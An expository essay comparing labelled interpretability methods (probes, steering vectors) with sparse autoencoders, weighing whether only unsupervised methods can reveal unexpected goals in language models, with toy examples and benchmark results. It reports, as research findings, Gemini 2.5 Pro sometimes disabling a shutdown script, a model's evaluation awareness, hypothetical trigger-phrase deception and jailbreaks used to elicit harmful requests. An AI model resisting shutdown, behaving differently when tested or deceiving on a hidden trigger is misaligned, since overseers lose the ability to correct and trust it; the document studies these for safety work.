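# The unknown-unknowns argument for unsupervised interpretability

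## How labelled and unlabelled methods read a model's activations

Interpretability is the effort to work out what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does. Developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the rules that a language model ends up following. Labelled interpretability methods start from examples that people have marked as showing or not showing a concept, meaning any property of a text, or of the model's processing, that words can describe. Unlabelled methods start from the network's internal numbers alone. According to the unknown-unknowns argument for unsupervised interpretability, labelled methods can find only what somebody thought to label, so only unlabelled methods could reveal a goal or mechanism that nobody expected.

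### Activations and directions

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, which its successive layers update. In a transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, researchers often take activations from the residual stream. This stream starts as a representation of the input, and each layer adds its output to it (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). One token at one layer therefore gives one vector, x, a point in a space of d dimensions.

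Reading x one number at a time, treating each unit of the network (a neuron) as a detector for one thing, mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

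A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model encodes more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but for a great many more at nearly right angles. If only a few concepts are present at a time, the small overlaps between their directions do little harm. A concept then corresponds to a direction, which is to say a particular pattern across many neurons, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions:

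x ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is the direction for one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the text. The dot product φ·x estimates this strength by measuring how far x extends along φ.

This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis, and it is an approximation. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every concept has such a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. They find good support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one. Linear probes need only the weak version, since each probe requires a direction for just one concept. Sparse autoencoders depend on the hypothesis more because they are trained to reconstruct whole activations from directions.

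### Starting from labels

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and estimates whether a named concept is present. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear kind. To build one, a researcher picks a concept, collects texts, and gives each text a label: 1 if the concept is present, 0 if it is absent. The researcher then runs the texts through the model, records the activations, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b in the formula

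p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. A score of 3 inside the brackets gives p of about 0.95, and a score of −3 gives about 0.05. Fitting adjusts w and b so that p is high on the texts labelled 1 and low on those labelled 0. The fitted w is a direction in activation space, and b sets how far along it an activation must lie for the probe to classify the concept as present. For a text of many tokens, one can average the scores over tokens, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) does for its simplest baseline.

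Researchers must name a concept and label inputs for it before they can fit a probe. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that probing requires a labelling function, a rule that assigns each input its label, and that building the data for a single concept may take substantial human effort. They also warn that a good score shows only that the activations carry information about the concept, not that the model uses that information to produce its output.

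A steering vector serves to change what a model does. The usual recipe is the difference in means. The researcher assembles two sets of prompts, D₊ showing the concept and D₋ not showing it, averages the activations over each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

v = mean of x over D₊ − mean of x over D₋

While the model generates text, the researcher replaces x at that layer with x + c·v. This pushes the output towards the concept if c is positive and away from it if c is negative. Computing v takes only two averages and a subtraction, with no classifier to fit.

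*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) contrasts an early method, activation addition, which subtracts the activations of one prompt from those of another, with contrastive activation addition, which averages over many such pairs. Two prompts differ in many ways besides the one of interest, and averaging tends to cancel the differences that vary from pair to pair. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that when the prompts come in matched pairs, the average of the paired differences is the same vector as the difference between the average activations of the two sets of prompts.

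Here the researcher supplies the name by sorting prompts into D₊ and D₋, and membership of a set serves as the label. The sorting needs care, because v picks up every consistent difference between the sets, including unintended ones. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions and randomises whether the answer that shows the behaviour is labelled A or B, since otherwise the vector might represent the letter. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround for cases with no natural opposite to put in D₋, which is to subtract the average over the full dataset. This reduces the need for counterexamples, but someone still has to pick out the texts that show the behaviour.

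### Starting without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network that researchers train on another model's activations. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) sample activations from a language model, train the autoencoder on them, and then interpret the features it learns.

The autoencoder has two parts. Its encoder turns the d numbers of x into a longer list z, with M entries:

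z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and M is usually several times d or more. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each latent corresponds to one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each weighted by how strongly its latent is active. This is the weighted sum from the linear representation hypothesis, with the directions learned in training. Older unsupervised techniques such as principal component analysis also extract directions from unlabelled activations, but Sharkey and colleagues observe that they cannot return more directions than there are dimensions, which is too few under superposition.

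Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the following loss small, averaged over a large body of text:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_M|)

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The term with λ is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activity of the latents. Without some constraint of this sort, an autoencoder with more latents than dimensions could copy x to its output without separating anything. With the penalty, the solution with the lowest total loss uses few latents for any one token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the intuition that a whole dataset may span a huge number of concepts while a single sentence contains only a few.

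The penalty does not count the active latents directly because, as Barez and colleagues explain, the derivative of a count is zero almost everywhere, which gives no useful gradient to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The L1 penalty does give a usable gradient, but the autoencoder could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every latent and lengthening the decoder columns to compensate. Holding the columns at length one prevents this.

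The sparsity penalty also makes latents too weak. For a single latent whose direction has length one and whose true strength in x is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2 (for a larger than λ/2), so the latent is too weak by λ/2 even when the concept is plainly there. The TopK variant avoids this by dropping the penalty and enforcing sparsity directly. Its encoder keeps the K largest latents for each token and sets the rest to zero, which leaves only the reconstruction error to minimise. Barez and colleagues report that K typically runs from 32 to about 150.

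Neither version includes any concept, so after training the researcher has a numbered list of latents, perhaps millions, without names. Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. Nobody can do this by hand for millions of latents, so they use a language model, a method called automatic interpretation. In the basic procedure that Peng and colleagues describe, the researcher gives a language model some texts on which the latent is highly active and some on which it is not, and asks what the highly active ones have in common. The answer, a phrase or a sentence, becomes the latent's description. To score the description, a language model marks whether the concept is present in each of a further set of texts. The more closely these marks match the latent's actual activity, the better the description. These marks are also labels, but they are made after training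 and are used only to check a name that the procedure has already proposed.

### One phrase by both routes

The phrase "going to see the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset" comes from the examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet.

With a labelled method, a researcher first decides what to look for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, then gathers sentences that mention it and sentences that don't. If none of the second set mentioned any bridge, a detector for bridges in general would separate the two sets perfectly well, so a careful researcher includes sentences about the Brooklyn Bridge and some of San Francisco's other sights. After fitting the probe, the researcher runs the phrase through the model, and the probe converts the activation at the token "Bridge" into a score for the Golden Gate Bridge, say 0.97.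 Detecting sunsets or travel plans would require other probes, because this score carries no information about them. Subtracting the activations for the second set from those for the first would also give a steering vector for the bridge.

Templeton and colleagues used the unlabelled method. They recorded residual-stream activations from the model's middle layer and trained three SAEs on them, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on any given token. In the largest SAE, latent number 31164353 is strongly active on the phrase "Golden Gate Bridge". Its other top examples include a remark about a park next to the bridge and a comparison with another bridge of a similar colour, so the common element is easy to identify. The team then had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations against the description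 "Golden Gate Bridge". The strongest activations all matched the description closely, while weaker ones also occurred on text about similar bridges, tourist attractions and other monuments. This is a favourable example because the team picked the latent for being straightforward to interpret.

The result also depends on the size of the dictionary, the set of directions an SAE learns. The 1-million-latent SAE has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which is active on the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel as well as the Golden Gate Bridge. A researcher who inspected the phrase through that latent would choose a broader name for what the model represents, and neither that name nor the narrower one was used in training.

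Labelled and unlabelled methods both produce a direction in activation space. A latent's decoder column, for example, can serve as a steering vector. Peng and colleagues recall that Anthropic manipulated the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge to make a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every response. Labelled methods find a direction using examples sorted by a person, while unlabelled methods use the statistics of the activations.

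### What "supervised" and "unsupervised" mean here

In this debate, a method is supervised if labels for a concept help determine the direction it returns, and unsupervised otherwise. Probes and difference-in-means steering vectors are supervised, and sparse autoencoders are unsupervised. Sharkey and colleagues describe the same contrast as a difference in where researchers start. They can start with a concept and look for the component of the network that corresponds to it, or start by breaking the network into components and then ask what each one does.

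Unsupervised methods still depend on human choices. Researchers choose the layer, the text to run through the model, the number of latents and the degree of sparsity, all of which affect which latents they get. The latents' descriptions are in human words, written by a language model trained on human text. Anyone who wants to find the bridge latent among 34 million has to search by description or with example texts, so the procedure again starts from a named concept. Contrast-consistent search is one intermediate method. It looks for a direction that separates true statements from false ones without using truth labels, by requiring the probabilities for a statement and its negation to be consistent. Sharkey and colleagues count it as more unsupervised than an ordinary probe, but note that it still needs a dataset with clear positive and negative cases.

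Peng and colleagues distinguish labelled from unlabelled methods by whether a concept is an input to the analysis or an output of it. The dispute is over how much this difference matters for safety. One question is whether it would take an unsupervised method to find a goal or mechanism that a model had acquired and nobody had thought to name. Another is how much safety work depends on finding such things, given that people can already monitor for known dangers by using probes and closely reading what the model writes.

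## The argument from labels and the pragmatic reply

The argument from labels builds on when researchers name a concept: before they fit a probe, but only after they train an SAE. In its strong form it has five premises:

1. To fit a probe or a steering vector, someone must label examples for a concept, and so must specify the concept first.
2. A labelled method therefore reveals nothing about concepts that nobody specified.
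3. A model may acquire a goal or mechanism that nobody would think to specify.
4. An unsupervised method returns directions without anyone specifying a concept, and these can include the direction for such a goal or mechanism.
5. Nothing else, such as reading what the model writes, would reveal it.

The conclusion is that only unsupervised interpretability can reveal a goal or mechanism that nobody expected. The two works that come closest to this argument make weaker claims, and neither asserts premise 5, which is needed to justify the word "only".

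### Concepts as inputs and as outputs

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues described two advantages of dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, over probes. First, an SAE is trained once and yields millions of directions, and finding a useful one then takes one or a few well-chosen prompts, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. Second, an unsupervised method can find abstractions and associations that researchers would not have predicted, and the team expected this to matter for future safety work. Their example was a latent for internal conflict, which they might not have thought to look for. It was active in a case study of deception about a word that the model had supposedly forgotten.

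A footnote adds the case of Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues had debated whether this network represents the board linearly. The network records whether the piece on a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, as was assumed when the debate began.

Labelling by the wrong property can make a probe miss a direction entirely. Suppose the activations include a term m·r, where r is a direction and m is +1 for a piece of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's piece. A researcher labels squares by colour and takes the difference in means. If black is to move in half of the positions, m averages zero over both the black pieces and the white ones, so the result has no component along r. Labelling the same squares by owner gives 2r. Templeton and colleagues correctly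 remark that dictionary learning would not have started from the assumption about colour, but they report no test of whether an SAE would have recovered the owner.

Alongside this comparison, they did run an experiment on known concepts. For a few latents, they took the positive and negative examples they had used to find the latent and subtracted the activations for one set from those for the other. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the texts that activated them most. Most of the directions also failed to steer the model as expected, even where the latent had worked. The team took this to suggest that probes may do worse than latents when there are very few examples, but left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

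Peng and colleagues, in a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, used the contrast to sort published results. In the large evaluations where SAEs lost to simple baselines, the researcher specifies the concept in advance, for example by asking whether a text mentions dogs or trying to make the model less sycophantic. In the studies where SAEs did well, the researcher is looking for concepts, such as what in a headline predicts how many people click on it or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. Probes and prompts can handle the first kind of task, but they are poorly suited to listing candidate concepts for the second.

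Peng and colleagues also explain why SAEs could fail at classification but succeed at discovery. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier built on latents is at a disadvantage to a probe built on the activation itself, and each case that a latent misses is an error in the final result. In discovery, once a latent has suggested a hypothesis, such as that surprise predicts clicks, the researcher can label headlines for surprise and test the hypothesis without using the activations again. An unreliable latent can still suggest a true hypothesis, and this test catches many of the false ones.

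The headline study uses figures for how many readers engaged with each headline as labels, but nobody labels the concepts. "Unsupervised discovery" is a slightly misleading name for the whole procedure, because the researchers use the engagement labels to help choose among the latents.

### What "unknown" means

In a footnote, Peng and colleagues define a concept as unknown when the researcher cannot specify it as the answer to the question at hand. For example, a researcher may understand surprise well without knowing that it predicts clicks. The owner of an Othello piece is unknown in the same way, although anyone can say what it means and building a labelled dataset for it is easy once somebody has suggested it.

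Sometimes a concept is known but an instance of it is unanticipated. For example, a model might deceive its users whenever a certain phrase appears, without anyone knowing about the phrase. People have a word for deception and can collect labelled examples of it. A probe trained on those examples may catch the new instance, depending on whether the model uses the same direction for deception there as in the examples.

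There may also be concepts for which people have no word. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes human concepts and machine concepts as two overlapping sets. It places probes in the overlap, as tools for communicating about concepts that people already have. Its example of something outside the overlap is whatever lay behind move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind it, if there was one. The paper also describes work by Schut and colleagues, who had more success with the chess program AlphaZero. They extracted concepts that were new to human players and taught them to four grandmasters, all holders of a world championship title.

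It is unclear how deep this last kind of unknown goes. Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that existing language suffices, and they concede that ordinary words may be able to describe any concept, though the description could be long and cumbersome. They argue that new words are still useful, because without the word "house" people would have to describe a house each time and could not form "houseboat". If they are right, a concept without a word is hard to talk about but not necessarily impossible to describe.

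Most of the evidence Peng and colleagues collect is about familiar concepts in unexpected places, such as surprise in headlines, or the concept of a rabbit, which a model represents before it writes a line of verse ending in "rabbit". This evidence supports unsupervised discovery in their sense of "unknown", but it gives little reason to think that SAEs can capture concepts people cannot readily express, such as the alien goals that the phrase "unknown unknowns" brings to mind.

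### A toy example

Suppose that a model's activations have the form

x = a·u + b·v

where u and v are directions of length one at right angles. Let a be 1 if a reply flatters the user and 0 if it does not, and let b be 1 if the reply is long and 0 if it is short. The researcher has labels for flattery only. If a share p₊ of the flattering replies are long, and a share p₋ of the plain ones, the class averages are u + p₊v and p₋v, so

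difference in means = u + (p₊ − p₋)v

When length is equally common in both classes, whether 5% of replies are long or 95%, the second term is zero and the result is exactly u. A score along u depends only on flattery, and the vector doesn't reveal that the model also represents length. This is ideal for a researcher who wants to detect flattery. But if v were the direction for a hidden goal, the vector wouldn't reveal the goal either, which is the failure that the argument from labels describes.

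The right angle between u and v matters for steering with u. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that steering along one direction also changes a second concept unless the two directions are orthogonal, and cites a case where steering towards positive sentiment made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. If u·v were 0.2, adding u would raise the reading along v by 0.2, even with perfectly balanced data.

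Now suppose 90% of the flattering replies are long, but only 10% of the plain ones are. The difference in means becomes u + 0.8v. The researcher still labels this vector "flattery", although it mixes flattery with length. Adding it to make replies more flattering also pushes them towards length, at four-fifths of the strength.

The mixture can look perfect as a probe. Scoring each reply by its dot product with u + 0.8v gives class averages of 1.72 and 0.08, so the cut-off halfway between them is 0.9.

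| Reply | Score | Position relative to the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering and long | 1.8 | 0.9 above |
| Flattering and short | 1.0 | 0.1 above |
| Plain and long | 0.8 | 0.1 below |
| Plain and short | 0 | 0.9 below |

All four fall on the correct side. Real activations also contain other things, which act roughly like noise. With independent noise of standard deviation 0.3 in every dimension, the probe would misclassify about 40% of the mismatched replies (short flattering ones and long plain ones) and about 1% of the rest. The mismatched replies make up a tenth of the data but would account for roughly four-fifths of the errors. A researcher who read through the errors would have a good chance of noticing the role of length.

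An ideal SAE, trained on the same activations without labels, would learn one latent for u and one for v, however correlated they are in the labelled set. It would return them as two numbered directions, with no indication of which one matters or what v is called.

Even this depends on the data and the training objective. If no reply in the training text is long, b is always 0 and there is no v to learn. If long flattering replies are common, the L1 penalty can favour an extra latent for the combination of u and v. Representing such a reply with two latents of strength 1 incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single latent along the diagonal (u + v)/√2, with strength √2, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of about 1.41λ.

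Such mixtures occur in practice. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) uses a language model to write pairs of prompts for steering images. If the pairs for age contrast a young woman with an old man, the age vector also changes gender. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) lists topic, writing style and length among the properties that a difference in means can absorb, and notes that some imbalance can remain after deliberate balancing. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) observes that a single steering vector contains several concepts and uses an SAE to separate them. An unlabelled method can therefore be used to inspect the vectors that a labelled method produces.

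### The pragmatic reply

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had moved away from SAEs after spending much of 2024 on them. The team grants a good part of the argument from labels. It calls SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, and it lists "Tools to surface hypotheses you wouldn't think of" among the things interpretability researchers are especially well placed to offer. But it holds that when researchers have a clear thing to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. The team cut back its work on SAEs because they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's level of investment, though it says explicitly that it does not consider them useless.

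Neel Nanda made almost exactly the same distinction as Peng and colleagues when he presented the team's change of direction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He said that SAEs are good for tasks where a researcher does not know what is happening in a system and wants hypotheses, but that they do worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the researcher more or less knows the concept and wants to detect or manipulate it.

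The two sides disagree about what to try first. Google DeepMind recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and using more complex methods only when these have failed. The team applied this rule when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Reading the chain of thought suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, so they investigated no further.

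That case bears directly on premise 5. The team had no explanation when it started, so this was discovery in Peng and colleagues' sense, and the team got its hypothesis from reading text. A chain of thought is unlabelled, like activations, but it is already in words.

Google DeepMind's leading example is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers at Anthropic reduced it in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. According to the same post, people had theorised about this behaviour for years before models showed it to any serious degree. The instance was unanticipated, but the concept already had a name, so researchers could apply a labelled method as soon as someone recognised the behaviour.

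Peng and colleagues anticipate the reply in a section on alternative views. They write that someone could accept their whole distinction and still see no reason to put more effort into SAEs, if they think the most important problems involve acting on known concepts. They answer with a list of open research questions: what undesirable behaviours language models exhibit, what features high-stakes decision tools rely on, and which symptoms in medical records predict outcomes. The list shows that discovery problems exist in many fields, but much of it comes from the social and health sciences, and it does not establish how much of AI safety involves discovery. They also acknowledge that others may find their distinction too sharp, since SAEs could still prove useful for known concepts, and they cite some results that suggest this.

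### How far labels reach

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it doesn't settle what counts as specifying a concept. A label can be broad enough to cover cases its author never imagined. For example, a probe for "deception" will catch a deceptive act with an unknown trigger if that act moves the activations along the probe's direction. In the toy example, a new kind of flattery still scores 1 along u as long as a is 1 for it. Whether models reuse directions in this way is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between concepts.

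Language models can also specify the concepts. They can propose thousands, write the texts and label them. Peng and colleagues mention work in which a language model picks the concepts through which a classifier makes its predictions, and they reply that the concepts are still fixed beforehand, whether by an expert or by a language model. That is fair as a point about definitions, but in practice the limit becomes what a language model would think of when asked for an exhaustive list, rather than what a researcher would think of. A concept with a common name is likely to be on such a list. Automation also makes it easy to produce biased pairs, as with the young woman and the old man, and nobody will read all of so many datasets.

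Premise 2, that a labelled method reveals nothing about concepts that nobody specified, is false as stated. The vector in the toy example contains 0.8v, which counts as contamination or as a finding depending on whether anyone examines it. A researcher can also look for unspecified concepts deliberately, by labelling an outcome instead of a concept. If the researcher sorts conversations by whether the model misbehaved and takes the difference in means, the result contains whatever differs on average between the two sets, whether or not anyone has named it.

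Hewitt and colleagues deliberately built something similar. They had Gemma, a Google language model, score several of its own responses to each instruction in a set. Then they taught the model a new word for a quality that nobody had specified. They adjusted only the word's input vector, so that asking for responses with this quality would make high-scoring ones more likely. The model wrote effusively and in rich language when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this new sense, and refused to help when asked for one that was extremely not good. The average scores for the two kinds of request differed only modestly, at 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5, but the experiment shows that labels can pick out a concept that the researchers could not have described in advance.

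Directions found by subtraction are harder to interpret than to find. Templeton and colleagues could not interpret any of theirs, though they used only a handful of examples for each.

Errors can also expose a concept that nobody specified, as they would in the toy example, but only if the data contain exceptions. Suppose that every flattering reply is long and every plain one is short. The difference in means is then u + v, the probe makes no errors on this set apart from those due to noise, and reading the replies cannot separate the two concepts. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a case where the confound is nearly perfect. The model classifies pairs of sentences as entailment or contradiction, and the steering vector comes from comparing items it gets right with items it gets wrong. On contradiction items, a right answer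 almost always means that the model output "contradiction", and a wrong one that it output "entailment". The vector therefore captures a preference for one answer over the other. Replacing the difference in means with a principal component of the same contrasts did not help, and accuracy on entailment items fell to 44.2%. A remedy has to address the confound itself, for example by balancing right and wrong answers across the classes or by swapping the answer labels, so somebody must first suspect the confound.

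A label can also make a model appear to have a concept it lacks. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* that a sufficiently powerful probe could read beliefs about beliefs out of a toy model too weak to reason about them, because the probe itself would be recognising them. Researchers guard against this by keeping probes simple and by testing whether changing the direction a probe finds changes the model's behaviour.

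### What people still do after training an SAE

Premise 4 is true of the training but much less true of the search that follows. Templeton and colleagues mainly searched by writing prompts about a concept of interest and checking which latents were active. They often added contrasting prompts and kept only the latents that stayed inactive on those. For security flaws in code, they fitted a linear classifier to the latents on a small set of safe and vulnerable examples. Most of the safety-relevant latents they report are for things people already worried about, such as deception, sycophancy, power-seeking and biological weapons. The team says it should surprise no one that these latents exist, since the model's varied training text includes many stories of betrayal and flattery.

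One of their searches was closer to discovery, because they chose the situation but not the concepts to look for. They asked the model questions about itself, such as "What is it like to be you?", and listed the latents most active on these questions but not on a question about the weather. The list included a latent for insincere replies such as "I'm fine", one for ghosts, souls and angels, and one for being trapped or confined. They warned that this activity does not show that the model has the properties the latents represent. For instance, a latent for destructive AI might be active when a model explains that it has been trained to be harmless.

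A familiar name can also mislead. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a unit that OpenAI researchers found in a network in 2017 and called the "sentiment neuron". Its activity matched human judgements of sentiment reasonably well. The name suggests that the network had learned the human concept, while the cases where the two differ remain unexamined. An SAE may well contain a direction for a concept that has no word, and automatic interpretation will still label it with the nearest available phrase. Researchers would then have found the direction but missed the concept, much as when a researcher labels Othello squares by colour.

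The dictionary may not contain the direction. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, even in the one layer they studied.

### The version that survives

The strong conclusion fails because premises 2 and 5 are false. Labels sometimes pick up concepts nobody specified, and reading what a model writes sometimes suggests a hypothesis nobody had. A narrower claim is more defensible. Labels, including labels for outcomes, can reveal v only if someone sorts the texts in a way that correlates with v. Reading can reveal v only if v leaves a recognisable trace in what the model writes or does. An unsupervised method needs neither condition, but v must be active often enough in the training text for a latent to form, and somebody must then have a reason to look at that latent. An SAE or a similar method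 is therefore the natural source of candidates, and a better probe would not replace it, when a mechanism is active in the available text, correlates with no distinction anyone has thought to draw, and leaves no recognisable trace in the output.

This claim does not cover a completely dormant goal. If the goal's direction is inactive in all the text that researchers run through the model, the SAE cannot learn it. The SAE helps only when the activations contain some trace of the goal before the goal shows in the model's behaviour.

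Unsupervised methods thus generate hypotheses without relying on anyone's list of concepts, which is close to what Peng and colleagues and Google DeepMind both say. They have no particular advantage in detecting or steering a concept once someone has specified it, and any candidate they produce needs checking, usually with labels. Premise 3 is only that a model may acquire something nobody would think to specify. The design of probes and autoencoders cannot show whether this happens often, or whether methods that need fewer resources would miss it when it does.

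## Benchmarks on concepts chosen in advance

In early 2025, three teams compared SAEs with simpler methods on concepts the researchers had chosen in advance, and the SAEs performed worse each time. Google DeepMind drew on all three results when it cut back its SAE research. The results bear less directly on the argument from labels, because each benchmark gave every method the concept at the start.

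### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, collected 113 datasets of texts, each labelled with the answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence follows from another, or whether a named athlete plays basketball. The main experiments used Google's open model Gemma-2-9B and Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for it. The team fitted ordinary probes to the activation at the last token. For an SAE probe, they passed the same activation through the SAE, then used the labels both to select the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and to fit a logistic regression to those latents alone.

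Each classifier's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The hope was that SAE probes would win when data was poor, though nobody expected them to win with plentiful clean data. A probe restricted to a few meaningful latents might be harder to mislead than one free to use any direction. To test this, the team varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and the share of flipped labels from 0% to 50%. For scarce data and unbalanced data, they measured what a practitioner would gain from adding SAE probes to the available methods. They picked the best of five standard methods on validation data, recorded its test AUC, and then repeated the selection with SAE probes among the candidates. Flipped labels corrupt the validation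 data too, so in that case they compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe.

On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance under any of these conditions. With full, balanced data, the selection procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly.

The team also tested eight tasks on altered inputs, where ordinary probes again did better overall. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a single latent scored 0.99 on the original texts. A language model had described this latent as responding to mentions of living rooms. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its score fell to 0.64, because the latent was active on the English phrase but not on the French one. Its description did not indicate this limit.

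An earlier Anthropic study found a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset by taking each latent's highest activity anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they let the ordinary probe draw on the whole text in a comparable way.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used concepts from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope SAE latents on the website Neuronpedia. It sampled 500 descriptions for each of four model layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, language models generated 144 training texts, half with the concept and half without. The evaluation texts included hard cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

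For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them gives zero overall. The table shows averages over the four layers. ReFT-r1, which the team introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | What it starts from | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
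|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Labelled texts | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Labelled texts | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | Labelled texts | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | The concept's name | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labels | Labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent chosen by description | The latent's description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Choosing the latent with labels instead of by its description closes about nine-tenths of the gap in detection. The dictionary therefore often held a latent that separated the texts fairly well, but its description didn't name the concept. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic descriptions favour individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and they attribute at least part of the SAEs' poor performance to this. This is also a problem for discovery, because anyone who searches a dictionary by description relies on the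 same descriptions. The test may also have been easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

The methods ranked differently on steering. Prompting beat everything else by a wide margin, and the linear probe, nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE. Having labels doesn't guarantee a good steering vector, because the result depends on how a method uses them.

### Harmful intent behind new jailbreaks

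Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team looked for a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage. They chose detecting harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, text designed to make a model comply with something it would otherwise refuse.

The team trained probes on 4,046 examples that used four jailbreaks, then tested them on 3,850 examples from different collections that used two new jailbreaks. To stop the probes from relying on alarming words, they also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones. For example, a training prompt might ask only for the number of words in the harmful text, while a test prompt might ask the model to repeat the text in capitals.

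A dense probe, meaning one fitted to the whole activation, scored 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar test set. No single latent from the original SAEs could fit the training data. A probe on about 20 latents fitted the training data and did well on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar test set. The team had predicted the opposite, that a few meaningful latents would carry over better to new jailbreaks.

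Further training the SAEs on chat data closed about half of the gap, and in some cases the best single latent then came close to the dense probe. Using five or more latents closed most of the gap, but generally not all of it.

### Why a probe should win

Much of this outcome follows from the loss of information that Peng and colleagues point to. If e is the error that the SAE's reconstruction x̂ leaves, then x = x̂ + e, and a probe with weights w gives

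w·x = w·x̂ + w·e

A probe that uses only the reconstruction loses the last term. Smith and colleagues measured the effect by fitting one probe to the activations and another to the reconstructions. With the original SAEs, the reconstruction probe's AUC was 0.0018 lower on new examples of the familiar kind and 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar set, where the team had expected SAEs to help.

A single latent has a further handicap. Gemma Scope's SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which passes a value through if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise returns zero. Suppose a researcher treats the concept as present when latent j exceeds some cut-off c above that threshold. This is the same rule as

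wⱼ·x + bⱼ > c

where wⱼ is the latent's row of encoder weights. The rule is itself a linear probe on x, with weights that SAE training fixed before anyone looked at a label. Fitting an ordinary probe means searching over all possible weights, wⱼ included. With enough data, the fitted probe should lose to the latent only if it has picked up a correlation that fails on the test set. For a combination of many latents the argument is looser, since the combination need not be linear in x, though the loss of information remains.

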